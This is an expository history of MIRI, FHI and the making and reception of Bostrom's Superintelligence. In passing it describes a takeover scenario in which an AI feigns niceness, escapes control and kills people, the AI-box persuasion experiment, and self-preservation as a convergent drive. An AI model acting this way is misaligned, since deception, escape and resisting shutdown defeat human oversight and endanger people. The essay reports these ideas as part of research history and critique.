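# MIRI, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the book Superintelligence

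## How did the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute come to work together?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were two of the first organisations to study the risk from machines more intelligent than people. MIRI is an American nonprofit that was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. FHI, a research group at the University of Oxford, closed in April 2024. The best-known book from their circle is *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded and directed FHI. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. He had discussed the prospect for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, and with a small network of people who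 moved between the two groups' blogs, conferences and staffs.

Yudkowsky set up the Singularity Institute with two donors in July 2000. The plan was to build an AI that could improve itself and would stay friendly while it did so. "Friendly AI" became Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for people. The institute relied mainly on private donations and stayed small, with three people on salary in both 2008 and 2009.

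FHI began in 2005 with a broader remit and a richer donor than the Singularity Institute. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Martin's school at Oxford gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was funding a project on it. Existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, was a second interest. AI worried several members, but it became a main research topic only around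 2010.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The personal connections are older than either institute. In the 1990s the Extropians were an online community of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the prominent members, along with the economist Robin Hanson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who both later held positions at FHI. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires and the author of FHI's final report, was also a member. Some messages from the group's mailing list survive, including *Re: Nextropians* (16 June 1999), in which Yudkowsky is appalled to learn that nobody had archived the list's early years. This evidence shows that the future colleagues read the same forum, but not that they were already working together.

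Yudkowsky soon had a mailing list of his own, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), on transhumanism and superintelligent AI. Its first email dates from 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. According to LessWrong's page on its own history, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how members reasoned, tried unsuccessfully to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence), and retreated into research on AI safety. When the research went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought future researchers would need.

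FHI wanted something similar, as one of its three main interests was how to think well about highly uncertain questions. On 20 November 2006 Hanson, an unpaid research associate of FHI, started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* with the institute's support. A blog post three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described the new blog as part of FHI and listed Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those behind it. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors that also includes Sandberg, two other FHI researchers, and Carl Shulman, who later worked for the Singularity Institute. Hanson and Yudkowsky did most of the writing.

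In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for a new forum, LessWrong, and *Overcoming Bias* became Hanson's personal blog. Some of the forum's first users came from SL4, according to *History of Less Wrong*. Both institutes claimed credit for the site. FHI could point to *About Less Wrong*, the page that introduced the forum, where Yudkowsky (2009) told visitors that FHI brought it to them, but that neither FHI nor Oxford necessarily endorsed the views on it. However, a company named Trike Apps hosted the site, and Yudkowsky had written most of the founding text. When someone asked in 2011 what FHI had contributed, one person replied that it was mainly an endorsement, a link, and Hanson's writing on the earlier blog. That seems about right for LessWrong, but it understates FHI's role in the earlier blog, where Yudkowsky spent more than two years writing for an audience that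 FHI had helped to gather.

### A book, a conference and a breakfast

The institutes' first substantial joint publication was *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. Its subjects included asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters. One was about the cognitive biases that distort people's judgment of such risks. The other was about AI, and offered three ways to picture a mind smarter than any human. It could be like a very gifted person who patents inventions and makes money on the stock market, or like a civilisation some centuries ahead of ours. Or its brain could differ in design from ours as ours does from a dog's, so that no amount of extra time would let us catch up. Publishing two chapters with Oxford raised Yudkowsky's standing, since he had no university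 post.

FHI held a conference on the same theme in 2008, where AI was one of several topics and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. He had also attended an early FHI workshop that, according to Ough, brought together people who had previously worked separately.

Contact between the organisations themselves is harder to document. The final report has a photograph from December 2012 of the two groups at breakfast after a conference, captioned as thinking about future plans. (The caption uses the name MIRI, though the name didn't change until some weeks later.) FHI had just hosted a two-day meeting in Oxford on the impacts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across many fields as people do. The photograph is good evidence that the two staffs discussed plans together, but the caption doesn't describe those plans.

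### Sotala's count

By 2011, donors to this cause were asking which institute used their money better. Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, tried to find out in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* (2011) by listing what each had produced in those three years. He took FHI's figures from its own achievement report. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he went through its blog and publications page. He left out fundraising and hiring because they were inputs, and he used Google Scholar's citation counts without removing self-citations.

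| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 to the journal articles | 1 |
| Invited lectures and conference talks | 95 | No count, but clearly fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | No count, but clearly fewer |
| Events | 3 academic meetings | Yearly Singularity Summits; two conferences on general AI |
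| Other work | Advice to 23 groups or events; a report on copying brains into software | The Sequences; LessWrong; 27 visiting fellows |
| Money | About $711,000 for October 2008 to September 2009 (estimate) | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala thought FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", but noted that FHI was less focused on AI. A donor who cared only about AI would have had to discount much of that record. Of the 59 citations, 39 went to a single paper on cognitive enhancement, which had been online in draft since 2006. One commenter pointed out that several FHI staff did work with little bearing on existential risk, such as a paper on John Locke's answer to a puzzle about perception.

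The right-hand column has the opposite problem, since its largest items are hard to count. The Sequences are Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, about a million words in total, and Sotala conceded that they might matter more than all the papers from both institutes combined. LessWrong had drawn over a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. He credited both to the Singularity Institute because he could not see what FHI had contributed to the forum. But many of the essays first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, which Hanson edited and FHI supported, so the table assigns to one institute some work that the two partly shared. He also left out *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the fan fiction through which Yudkowsky reached many people who would never have read a paper on AI.

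FHI's budget in the table is a commenter's estimate. FHI's annual report listed about £231,000 in donations for the year and stated that private philanthropists supplied roughly half of the budget, so the commenter doubled the donations and converted the result into dollars. Another reader calculated that salaries could account for only about £180,000 of the total and asked where the rest went. People who replied suggested university charges, conferences, travel and pensions. The estimate looks reasonable against the later figures in the final report, where Martin's funding works out at around £200,000 a year. If so, the two institutes were much closer in size than their outputs suggest. For half of the period, Bostrom and Sandberg were FHI's only research staff.

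### Who did what

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Singularity Institute and would soon become its executive director, called the two bodies "quite nicely complementary" in a comment under Sotala's post. FHI had Oxford's name, which brought credibility and funding, so it could produce peer-reviewed papers, university-press books and academic conferences. The Singularity Institute did not answer to a university and could do "weird things" that worked. His examples were the Sequences, the Harry Potter story, the forum, and the Singularity Summit, a popular conference that had attracted academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers. He also credited the Singularity Institute with early theoretical work on Friendly AI from 2001, when, in his view, nobody else in machine ethics was close.

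Muehlhauser was hardly a neutral judge, but Sandberg describes FHI in much the same way and is more open about the drawbacks. FHI's researchers felt bound to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong commenter who explained that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" because it lacked private money. The Singularity Institute was freer to choose its topics, but almost nobody cited its papers.

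Another commenter in 2011 thought the two were converging, since FHI had started with academic respect and moved towards existential risk, while the Singularity Institute had started with existential risk and was moving towards academic respect. The commenter suggested that the Singularity Institute might eventually hand its general work on existential risk to FHI. Something like that had happened by October 2013, when Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser says that MIRI had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and rationality training. He says that other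 groups, including FHI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Centre for Effective Altruism, were now doing that work, so MIRI could concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

FHI's growth made it easier for MIRI to shift from strategy to technical work, but on this evidence it was not the main cause. Muehlhauser, who dated the change to the beginning of 2013, mentioned FHI at the end of his list of reasons. He also thought that nobody else would do the technical work, that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design AI systems, and that mathematics attracted more capable people and was better received by academics. Yudkowsky argued more simply that MIRI should solve the problem because the rest of the world was not doing so.

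### Joint papers and shared staff

Despite the division of labour, people from the two institutes also worked together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky co-wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter that circulated for some years before appearing in the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. They argue that engineers cannot make a general AI safe by listing good behaviours in advance, because it will meet situations that nobody foresaw; engineers have to verify what the system is trying to do. They also argue that an artificial mind with the same functions and conscious experience as a human one would have the same moral status, whatever its material or origin. Finally, they argue that an AI able to rewrite itself would probably keep its original goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, so the first choice of goals could have lasting effects.

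Bostrom also wrote with Yudkowsky's colleagues. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists "Why We Need Friendly AI" (2013), written with Muehlhauser and published in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. The title shows an Oxford professor using Yudkowsky's term, "Friendly AI." He and Shulman published "How Hard is AI?" (2012) in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It examines a common argument for optimism about AI, that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. The difficulty is that anyone making this argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. Bostrom had worked on this kind of selection effect since before FHI existed, and here he and Shulman, a Singularity Institute researcher, applied it to forecasting AI.

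Shulman was the most regular of these collaborators. In 2013 he joined Bostrom and FHI's Stuart Armstrong on "Racing to the Precipice", which models how a winner-takes-all prize can push competing AI teams to favour speed over caution. In 2014 he and Bostrom wrote a paper on embryo selection. Armstrong meanwhile worked with Sotala, by then a research associate of the Singularity Institute, on a study of past predictions about AI. They found that experts' dates for its arrival were hard to tell apart from amateurs'.

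FHI had hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012, both to work on technical AI safety, which until then had been much more the Singularity Institute's speciality than FHI's. Dewey also used LessWrong, the forum the two institutes shared, to ask readers for donations to FHI in September 2014. In November 2013 FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop in Oxford, led by MIRI. In July 2014, the month Bostrom's book came out in Britain, it hosted another to help develop a technical agenda for AI safety.

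## What did MIRI's researchers contribute to Superintelligence?

*Superintelligence* began as a chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom started writing in 2009, but he found more to say about AI than one chapter could hold. According to Sandberg, an FHI study group on artificial general intelligence discussed the manuscript as it grew and produced several papers. FHI also gave an early version to people at its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, the institute's first conference explicitly about AI, so outsiders could comment on the book more than three years before it came out. A reading group went through a later draft in 2013.

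This openness makes it hard to tell whose ideas ended up in the book. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that ideas leaked both ways between his drafts and a wider conversation, and that the influences are "too many to fully document".

### Names in the acknowledgments and endnotes

Bostrom thanks 60 people, listed alphabetically, for extensive discussions. They include Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon (who had worked at the Singularity Institute) and three younger researchers with ties to MIRI: Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace. The list also includes the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Elon Musk, so we can't infer much from it about how much someone shaped the book. Muehlhauser and Shulman are in a smaller group of eleven people who gave especially detailed comments. Malo Bourgon, who later became MIRI's chief executive, and Alex Vermeer helped prepare the manuscript.

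Some of these people joined MIRI only when the book was nearly done. In March 2014, four months before publication, MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Fallenstein, who had attended four of its workshops, and Grace, who had written a study of algorithmic progress for it and joined part-time. Their discussions with Bostrom probably came earlier. Muehlhauser was already MIRI's executive director, and Vermeer had joined in 2012, according to MIRI's staff page. Bostrom relied mostly on people at FHI, including Armstrong, Dewey, Drexler and Sandberg, for advice and research help on particular parts of the book.

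The endnotes are better evidence, because in them Bostrom credits specific ideas to particular people. He cites Yudkowsky for the warning that a safety measure can work in one setting and fail disastrously when the setting changes. He also describes Yudkowsky's informal experiment, in which a person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours of text chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. The "AI" escaped in three of five cases. In other notes he cites Salamon on economic models of an intelligence explosion and Shulman on how copied minds might cooperate.

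Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and former director of research at the Singularity Institute, gave Yudkowsky much more credit in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review article that shares the book's main title. He thought Yudkowsky had already expressed every one of the book's "Big Ideas" somewhere, though he granted that Bostrom had added many detailed ideas and the rigour of a first-rate analytic philosopher. Goertzel had read both men for years and had organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012, so his view is informed, but it is better supported for some of the ideas than for others.

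### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's clearest contribution is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which takes up much of chapter 13. Bostrom asks which goal engineers should choose if they could give a superintelligence any goal they liked. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations accepted slavery and watched torture for entertainment, and ours is probably making serious moral mistakes too. Even someone certain that only pleasure matters would have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one. If engineers built in today's answers, they could make our errors permanent.

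Bostrom therefore favours indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of values. His main example is the definition of CEV that Yudkowsky published in 2004. It describes what humanity would wish for under a series of conditions:

| Yudkowsky's wording | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "knew more, thought faster" | We had more information, were smarter and had thought things through further. |
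| "were more the people we wished we were" | We were closer to our own ideals of character. |
| "had grown up farther together" | We had learned and improved ourselves in suitable contact with one another. |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | The AI acts only on wishes that it can predict with fairly high confidence. Otherwise it holds back. |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | The AI acts only where people's idealised wishes broadly agree. It needs less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer everyone towards one. |
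| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Our wishes about our wishes count too. An alcoholic may not want the desire for drink to carry any weight. |

Yudkowsky gave seven arguments for this scheme. Bostrom merges three of them into the argument that nobody can write a list of rules for a humane and helpful AI without unintended consequences, so it is safer to point the AI at the source of our values. The other four, which he keeps separate, are that CEV leaves room for moral progress, stops a few programmers from deciding everyone's future, gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence, and leaves humanity in charge. Humanity stays in charge because CEV is only a starting process, which runs once and then replaces itself with whatever people's idealised wishes call for. That could be a watchful guardian,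 a world government or nothing at all, in which case the AI would shut itself down.

One objection to CEV is that human values differ too much to blend, just as mixing everyone's favourite dishes would not make a good meal. Bostrom replies that CEV does not require blending, since the AI acts only where people's wishes agree. People with different tastes still want their food not to be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. He adds that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both accept CEV, because each would expect the rest of humanity to come round to their own view after enough reflection. But at least one of them would be disappointed, so their agreement depends partly on not knowing what CEV would produce.

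Bostrom points out that the requirement for broad agreement could block protection for animals or digital minds if some people's idealised wishes were ungenerous. Somebody also has to decide whose wishes count at the start. Bostrom mentions embryos, the dead, future people and extraterrestrials as hard cases, and suggests starting with all living adults and using the result to determine whether to include anyone else.

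He then compares CEV with alternatives. Under "moral rightness", the AI would use its superior intelligence to work out what is morally right, and do it. This avoids the question of whose wishes count, but doing what is right might require more than we are willing to give. If the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the AI might kill everyone by turning all the matter it can reach into machinery for pleasure. Under the milder "moral permissibility", the AI would follow our CEV as long as it does nothing wrong. That would not save us if only the best action is morally permissible. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and give up the other hundred billion galaxies, and he accepts that this means not putting morality above everything else.

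The last alternative is to tell the AI to do what we mean. An order to be "nice" works only if the AI understands what its programmers intended by the word and wants to comply, so their intention is what guides it. But to explain what we mean in general, we would have to describe what we would choose if we had more time, knowledge and intelligence, which brings us back to CEV.

Goertzel is largely right on this subject. The proposal, its definition and most of the reasons for it come from Yudkowsky, as Bostrom acknowledges. Bostrom adds the general category of indirect normativity, a comparison with older philosophical theories about what an ideal observer would approve of, and a more critical look at the alternatives.

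### Orthogonality, convergence and paperclips

The book's case for danger starts from two claims about goals. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island, or about making paperclips. Bostrom argues that the ability to find good means is useful for any end. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so the thesis doesn't depend on whether a fully rational being would have to care about morality. A machine could fall short of full rationality and still outwit us. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid, which would not stay intelligent for long.

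Yudkowsky had argued along these lines for years. Bostrom quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's AI chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive, and Yudkowsky used the example to show that people project human desires onto minds that need not share them. Bostrom gave the "orthogonality thesis" its name and a careful statement in "The Superintelligent Will", a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*. Armstrong defended the thesis in a paper a year later.

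The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists five, which are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He owes this idea mainly to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2007 and 2008 that advanced AIs would have certain "basic drives" unless their designers prevented it. Yudkowsky made the same point briefly in his 2008 chapter, writing that an AI need not hate people to use their atoms for something else. Bostrom calls Omohundro's papers pioneering and says the underlying idea is the same as his own. He objects mainly to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. For example, nobody has a drive to file tax returns, though most people file them and doing so helps them avoid trouble whatever else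 they want from life.

Bostrom also describes exceptions to convergence. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. It might have a goal about what kind of agent to be, such as one that values compassion over comfort. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

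In FHI's final report, Sandberg gives the orthogonality and convergence theses as examples of how FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community". That is fair for orthogonality, if "formalized" means that FHI's philosophers named a loose idea, worded it precisely and published it in an academic journal. They did not prove it or express it mathematically. The description gives FHI too much credit for convergence, since Omohundro had already set out the argument in papers.

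Goertzel doubted that either thesis shows much. He argued that many things are possible in principle but never happen, and that nobody knows whether a "wide range" of goals means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent. His main objection was that people will build and teach the first advanced AIs, so their goals will not be those of a mind picked at random. In 2010 he had criticised the Singularity Institute for treating disaster as nearly certain on such grounds, and he thought Bostrom's version of the argument was more sober but no stronger.

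The best reply is in the book itself, where Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, is much easier to program than human flourishing or justice, so a team in a hurry would be likely to choose a simple one. This answers the point about randomness because it doesn't rely on a random draw, but it assumes that programmers write the goal down. Goertzel had in mind an AI that learns complex values by interacting with people. Training on human language, as developers do now, is closer to his picture than to Bostrom's. It still leaves open whether the system learns the right values, as Goertzel accepted.

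The most famous illustration of these ideas, the AI that turns everything into paperclips, has a disputed origin. Writers usually credit Bostrom, who used it in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Yudkowsky has said that the example began with him. In his version, the designers lose control of the AI's goals, and it ends up valuing tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. In Bostrom's version, the AI's top goal is to make paperclips from the start. By 2003 the two men had been reading the same mailing lists for years, so the date of the first published version does not show who thought of it first.

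### How fast could an intelligence explosion be?

Bostrom's formula for an intelligence explosion is a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort can come from the project's own staff, from the rest of the world or from the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the moment when the system contributes more than everyone else combined.

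A small example shows why the crossover matters. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and one unit of optimisation power raises its intelligence by 1 per year. If an outside team supplies one unit throughout, the system reaches 2 after one year and 6 after five. Now suppose the system does the work itself, with optimisation power equal to its current intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially, at a rate of 1 per year at first and 2 per year once it has reached 2. The system reaches about 2.7 after one year, 7.4 after two and 148 after five.

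How fast the system improves depends on how recalcitrance changes. If it rises in step with intelligence, the extra power and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the self-improving system has only reached 6 after five years, like the one with the outside team. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. In one case Bostrom works through, a system's capacity at first doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and the one after that takes less than five. The curve approaches infinity at 18 months, though physical limits would stop the growth before then.

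Bostrom thinks recalcitrance would probably be low around human level. A project whose AI runs on a single PC could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, and the AI could read the whole internet. But he also considers that the first human-level AI might need expensive supercomputers and so be harder to scale up, and he concludes that a slow transition remains possible.

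Yudkowsky had been making arguments like this since his teens. Goertzel quotes his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that AIs then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the whole infinite series is over within four years. An endnote in *Superintelligence* credits Yudkowsky with a 2008 example similar to Bostrom's exponential case. The statistician I. J. Good had already described the general idea in 1965.

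In 2013 MIRI published Yudkowsky's long report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which addresses nearly the same question as Bostrom's formula. Yudkowsky asked how much more an AI improves when it reinvests its intelligence in improving itself, and he looked for evidence in the evolution of human brains, computer chess and the history of computer chips. Bostrom's version is easier to grasp because it separates the effort from the difficulty, but Yudkowsky explains more about what evidence could settle the matter. Neither could measure the key quantity, and Bostrom calls his formula "merely qualitative" until someone decides how to measure its terms.

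### Where Bostrom went his own way

Goertzel's verdict fits least well where Bostrom considers futures other than a quick takeover by a single AI. To judge whether one project would get far ahead, Bostrom looks at six technologies that rival powers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The gap between the leader and the nearest follower ranged from about one month to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before a second project could start, while one lasting decades would leave time for several. He also spends a whole chapter on a world with many competing AIs, where wages might collapse and populations of digital workers might grow until most of them live at subsistence level. This is closer to the interests of Hanson, FHI's economist, than to Yudkowsky's. But the chapter also cites a 2010 paper by Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, on groups of copied minds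 that act as one, the kind of contribution Goertzel misses by focusing on Yudkowsky.

Bostrom also gives much more attention than MIRI did to brain emulation, scanning a human brain and running it as software. He and Sandberg had published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. In *Superintelligence* he uses it to show how recalcitrance can drop suddenly. The first emulation would need great advances in scanning and perhaps hundreds of machines, but programmers could then improve it by changing code. He expects more warning than with other kinds of AI, because somebody would probably emulate an insect or a mouse first.

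In his review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Miles Brundage called the book "a seminal contribution" to several fields, including the study of catastrophic risk and the design of safe AI. Much of what Goertzel wrote is compatible with this assessment, since a book can open up a field with ideas that were already circulating on mailing lists.

Bostrom's tone also differs from Yudkowsky's. In the preface, Bostrom warns that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", and that he may have missed something important enough to overturn all his conclusions. He nevertheless thinks the alternatives are worse, especially the view that we can safely ignore the subject for now. Goertzel thought Bostrom hedged so carefully that nobody could prove him wrong, while still leaving readers with the impression that disaster was likely. This is a reasonable complaint about the chapter titled "Is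 the default outcome doom?", since the book has no matching chapter on the chances of utopia. It is less fair to the chapter on speed, where Bostrom commits to the view that a takeoff, if it happens, will probably be explosive.

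## How did MIRI promote the book, and what happened in its reading group?

MIRI was using *Superintelligence* about nine months before it went on sale. At the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, Muehlhauser said that he was starting a reading group on the nearly complete draft and getting some participants in MIRI's mathematics workshops to join. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he wanted the smartest people in the world to think about strategy as well as work on the technical problems, and Bostrom's draft was "all about the strategic picture". MIRI was leaving most strategy research to FHI and other groups by then, so the draft gave its mathematicians a way to learn the subject.

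That autumn, Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters in the newsletter *Greetings from the Executive Director* that MIRI's document production team was helping to prepare the book for publication and that it was "a very good book". He gave higher praise to *Our Final Invention*, by the documentary maker James Barrat, which had just come out, calling it the best book yet on how to get good outcomes from smarter-than-human AI.

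MIRI promoted the book mainly when the American edition appeared in September 2014. It divided the book into weekly portions in a preliminary reading guide and announced an online reading group on its blog on 31 August. *MIRI's September Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) listed the group as its first news item and also told readers about Bostrom's book tour of the United States and Europe. Kurzweil Library, a website devoted to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, passed on the invitation three days later in *Superintelligence reading group* (2014). All this cost MIRI little, and the more than $400,000 it had just raised in a summer campaign was for its research programme.

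Muehlhauser also compiled a list of research questions about superintelligence, many of them related to parts of the book. He and Katja Grace, the researcher MIRI had hired part-time that spring, turned one of them into detailed instructions. Their *Project guide* asks for a list of concrete ways in which an AI that outperforms people at every kind of mental work might gain influence over world affairs. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a workshop in January 2015, still referred readers to Muehlhauser's questions. Muehlhauser's list probably mattered more to researchers than the announcements did, since it gave them questions to work on after reading the book.

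### Twenty-nine Mondays

Grace ran the reading group on LessWrong for MIRI. In *Superintelligence reading group*, Grace (2014) invited newcomers and experts, people who had already read the book, and people who had no time to read it. The first post went up at 6 pm Pacific time on Monday 15 September 2014, and another followed every Monday, including around Christmas. Each covered about half a chapter. The 29th and last appeared on the evening of 30 March 2015, or 31 March in Universal Time.

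In a typical post, Grace summarised the week's reading in short points, often with page numbers, and added her own notes. She often included "another view" from someone whose opinion differed from Bostrom's, then suggested research projects and told people what to read next. She posted each discussion question as a separate comment so that the answers to it would stay together.

Many of the projects came from Muehlhauser's list. One project suggested in *SRG 4*, the post on enhancing human brains and organisations, was to find out how well IQ predicts success, as a guide to what enhanced people might achieve. In week 8, Grace warned readers that she had taken almost all the projects from the list without looking into them further.

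### Elephants and mice

That week's post, *Superintelligence 8*, is about the chapter on what a superintelligent AI could do. Bostrom argues that an AI with one strong skill could use it to acquire others. For instance, an AI that is good at AI research could give itself social skills. He lists six "superpowers", meaning tasks at which a system far outperforms the rest of civilisation combined. They are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money.

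In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes human control if it needs to. Then it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't resist. As a measure of what would be at stake, Bostrom estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could reach enough matter and energy for at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations, or 10⁵⁸ human lives run as software.

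The chapter opens with the claim that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small improvement in their brains. For the opposing view, Grace quoted a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brains had grown much more than that before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with us as we do with a mouse, but Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

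Grace asked the group about Davis's criticism but did not answer it in the post. One person replied that both kinds of machine could exist. Mice have less to fear from elephants than from people, this person argued, but a world that has produced elephants might soon produce people too. The person thus conceded Davis's main point that more intelligence does not always bring more power.

In a discussion of culture, one participant in the reading group asked why Bostrom credited general intelligence for human power, when people may owe it to being good at storing and passing on knowledge. Another listed three abilities that scholars have proposed as the source of the human advantage: using symbols, nesting ideas inside one another, and sharing intentions. A third argued that intelligence alone achieves little, because people 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees than to us in what they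 could do. Someone objected that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

If culture is what matters, elephants are a poor model for AI, because a machine, unlike an elephant, could start with much of what people have written down. This weakens both Davis's comparison and Bostrom's view that a few mental skills are the decisive advantage.

The group also discussed whether one narrow skill might be enough for a takeover. One participant worried about a share-trading program that captured trillions of dollars and gave its owners the means to develop stronger AI. Another thought the world would shut the stock markets first and make people buy shares in person. A third doubted that trading could earn more than some billions unless the AI also bought and ran companies, which would take much broader abilities.

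A newcomer who shared Elon Musk's fears about AI wanted an international treaty, like those on nuclear weapons and landmines. Someone replied that governments would push for a ban and then fund secret projects, since the United States had refused to give up landmines and superintelligent AI would be far more useful. Another participant thought people were dismissing policy too quickly. Regulation might be hard, but so was the alternative of developing some safe kind of AI before anyone else developed a powerful one.

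### Racing and cooperating

The reading group's second-to-last post, *Superintelligence 28*, covered Bostrom's argument that AI projects should cooperate so that they don't race each other and neglect safety. He suggests they start early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from cooperation.

Grace thought Bostrom had described the race badly. In his account, a team's performance depends on its ability and luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. She pointed out that if precautions only reduced performance, no team would take any, with or without rivals. But a team gains nothing by winning if its AI destroys the world. Suppose a reckless team has a 60 per cent chance of winning but only a 10 per cent chance that its AI is safe. Its chance of winning safely is 6 per cent. If precautions reduce its chance of winning to 40 per cent but make its AI 90 per cent likely to be safe,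 the figure rises to 36 per cent. Competition can therefore leave teams with less safety than they would like without reducing it to the minimum. Grace believed Bostrom had meant a model of this kind, which he had developed with Armstrong and Shulman.

Brundage, who praised the book in a review later that year, gave the other view that week. He noted that many of Bostrom's proposals assume that AI is easy to improve once it reaches a certain level. A secret international project, for example, makes less sense if progress is long and gradual. He also doubted that safety and capability always compete, because customers might reward careful companies and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. He thought that "AI" was too broad a category for planning, because researchers can choose which kinds to develop.

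One participant thought none of this was relevant because people should concentrate on the cases where incentives do not help. A software developer was more worried about the international project itself. The developer argued that small teams who share an office and a language write the best software, and that Bostrom seemed to have reasoned from first principles without consulting enough people who build things. The developer suggested that one core team write the AI while outside teams look for flaws. A team that found a bug might earn the right to write the next version. This proposal is more practical than much of the chapter, but it still depends on governments agreeing who the core team should be.

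### Other objections

Grace had reservations about earlier chapters too. Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence: those that are faster than people, those made of many smaller minds, and those that think better. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace wrote that these were different ways for intelligence to improve, and that "forms" was a misleading word for them. She also suspected that one fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, since it would not have to divide up the task or spend time communicating.

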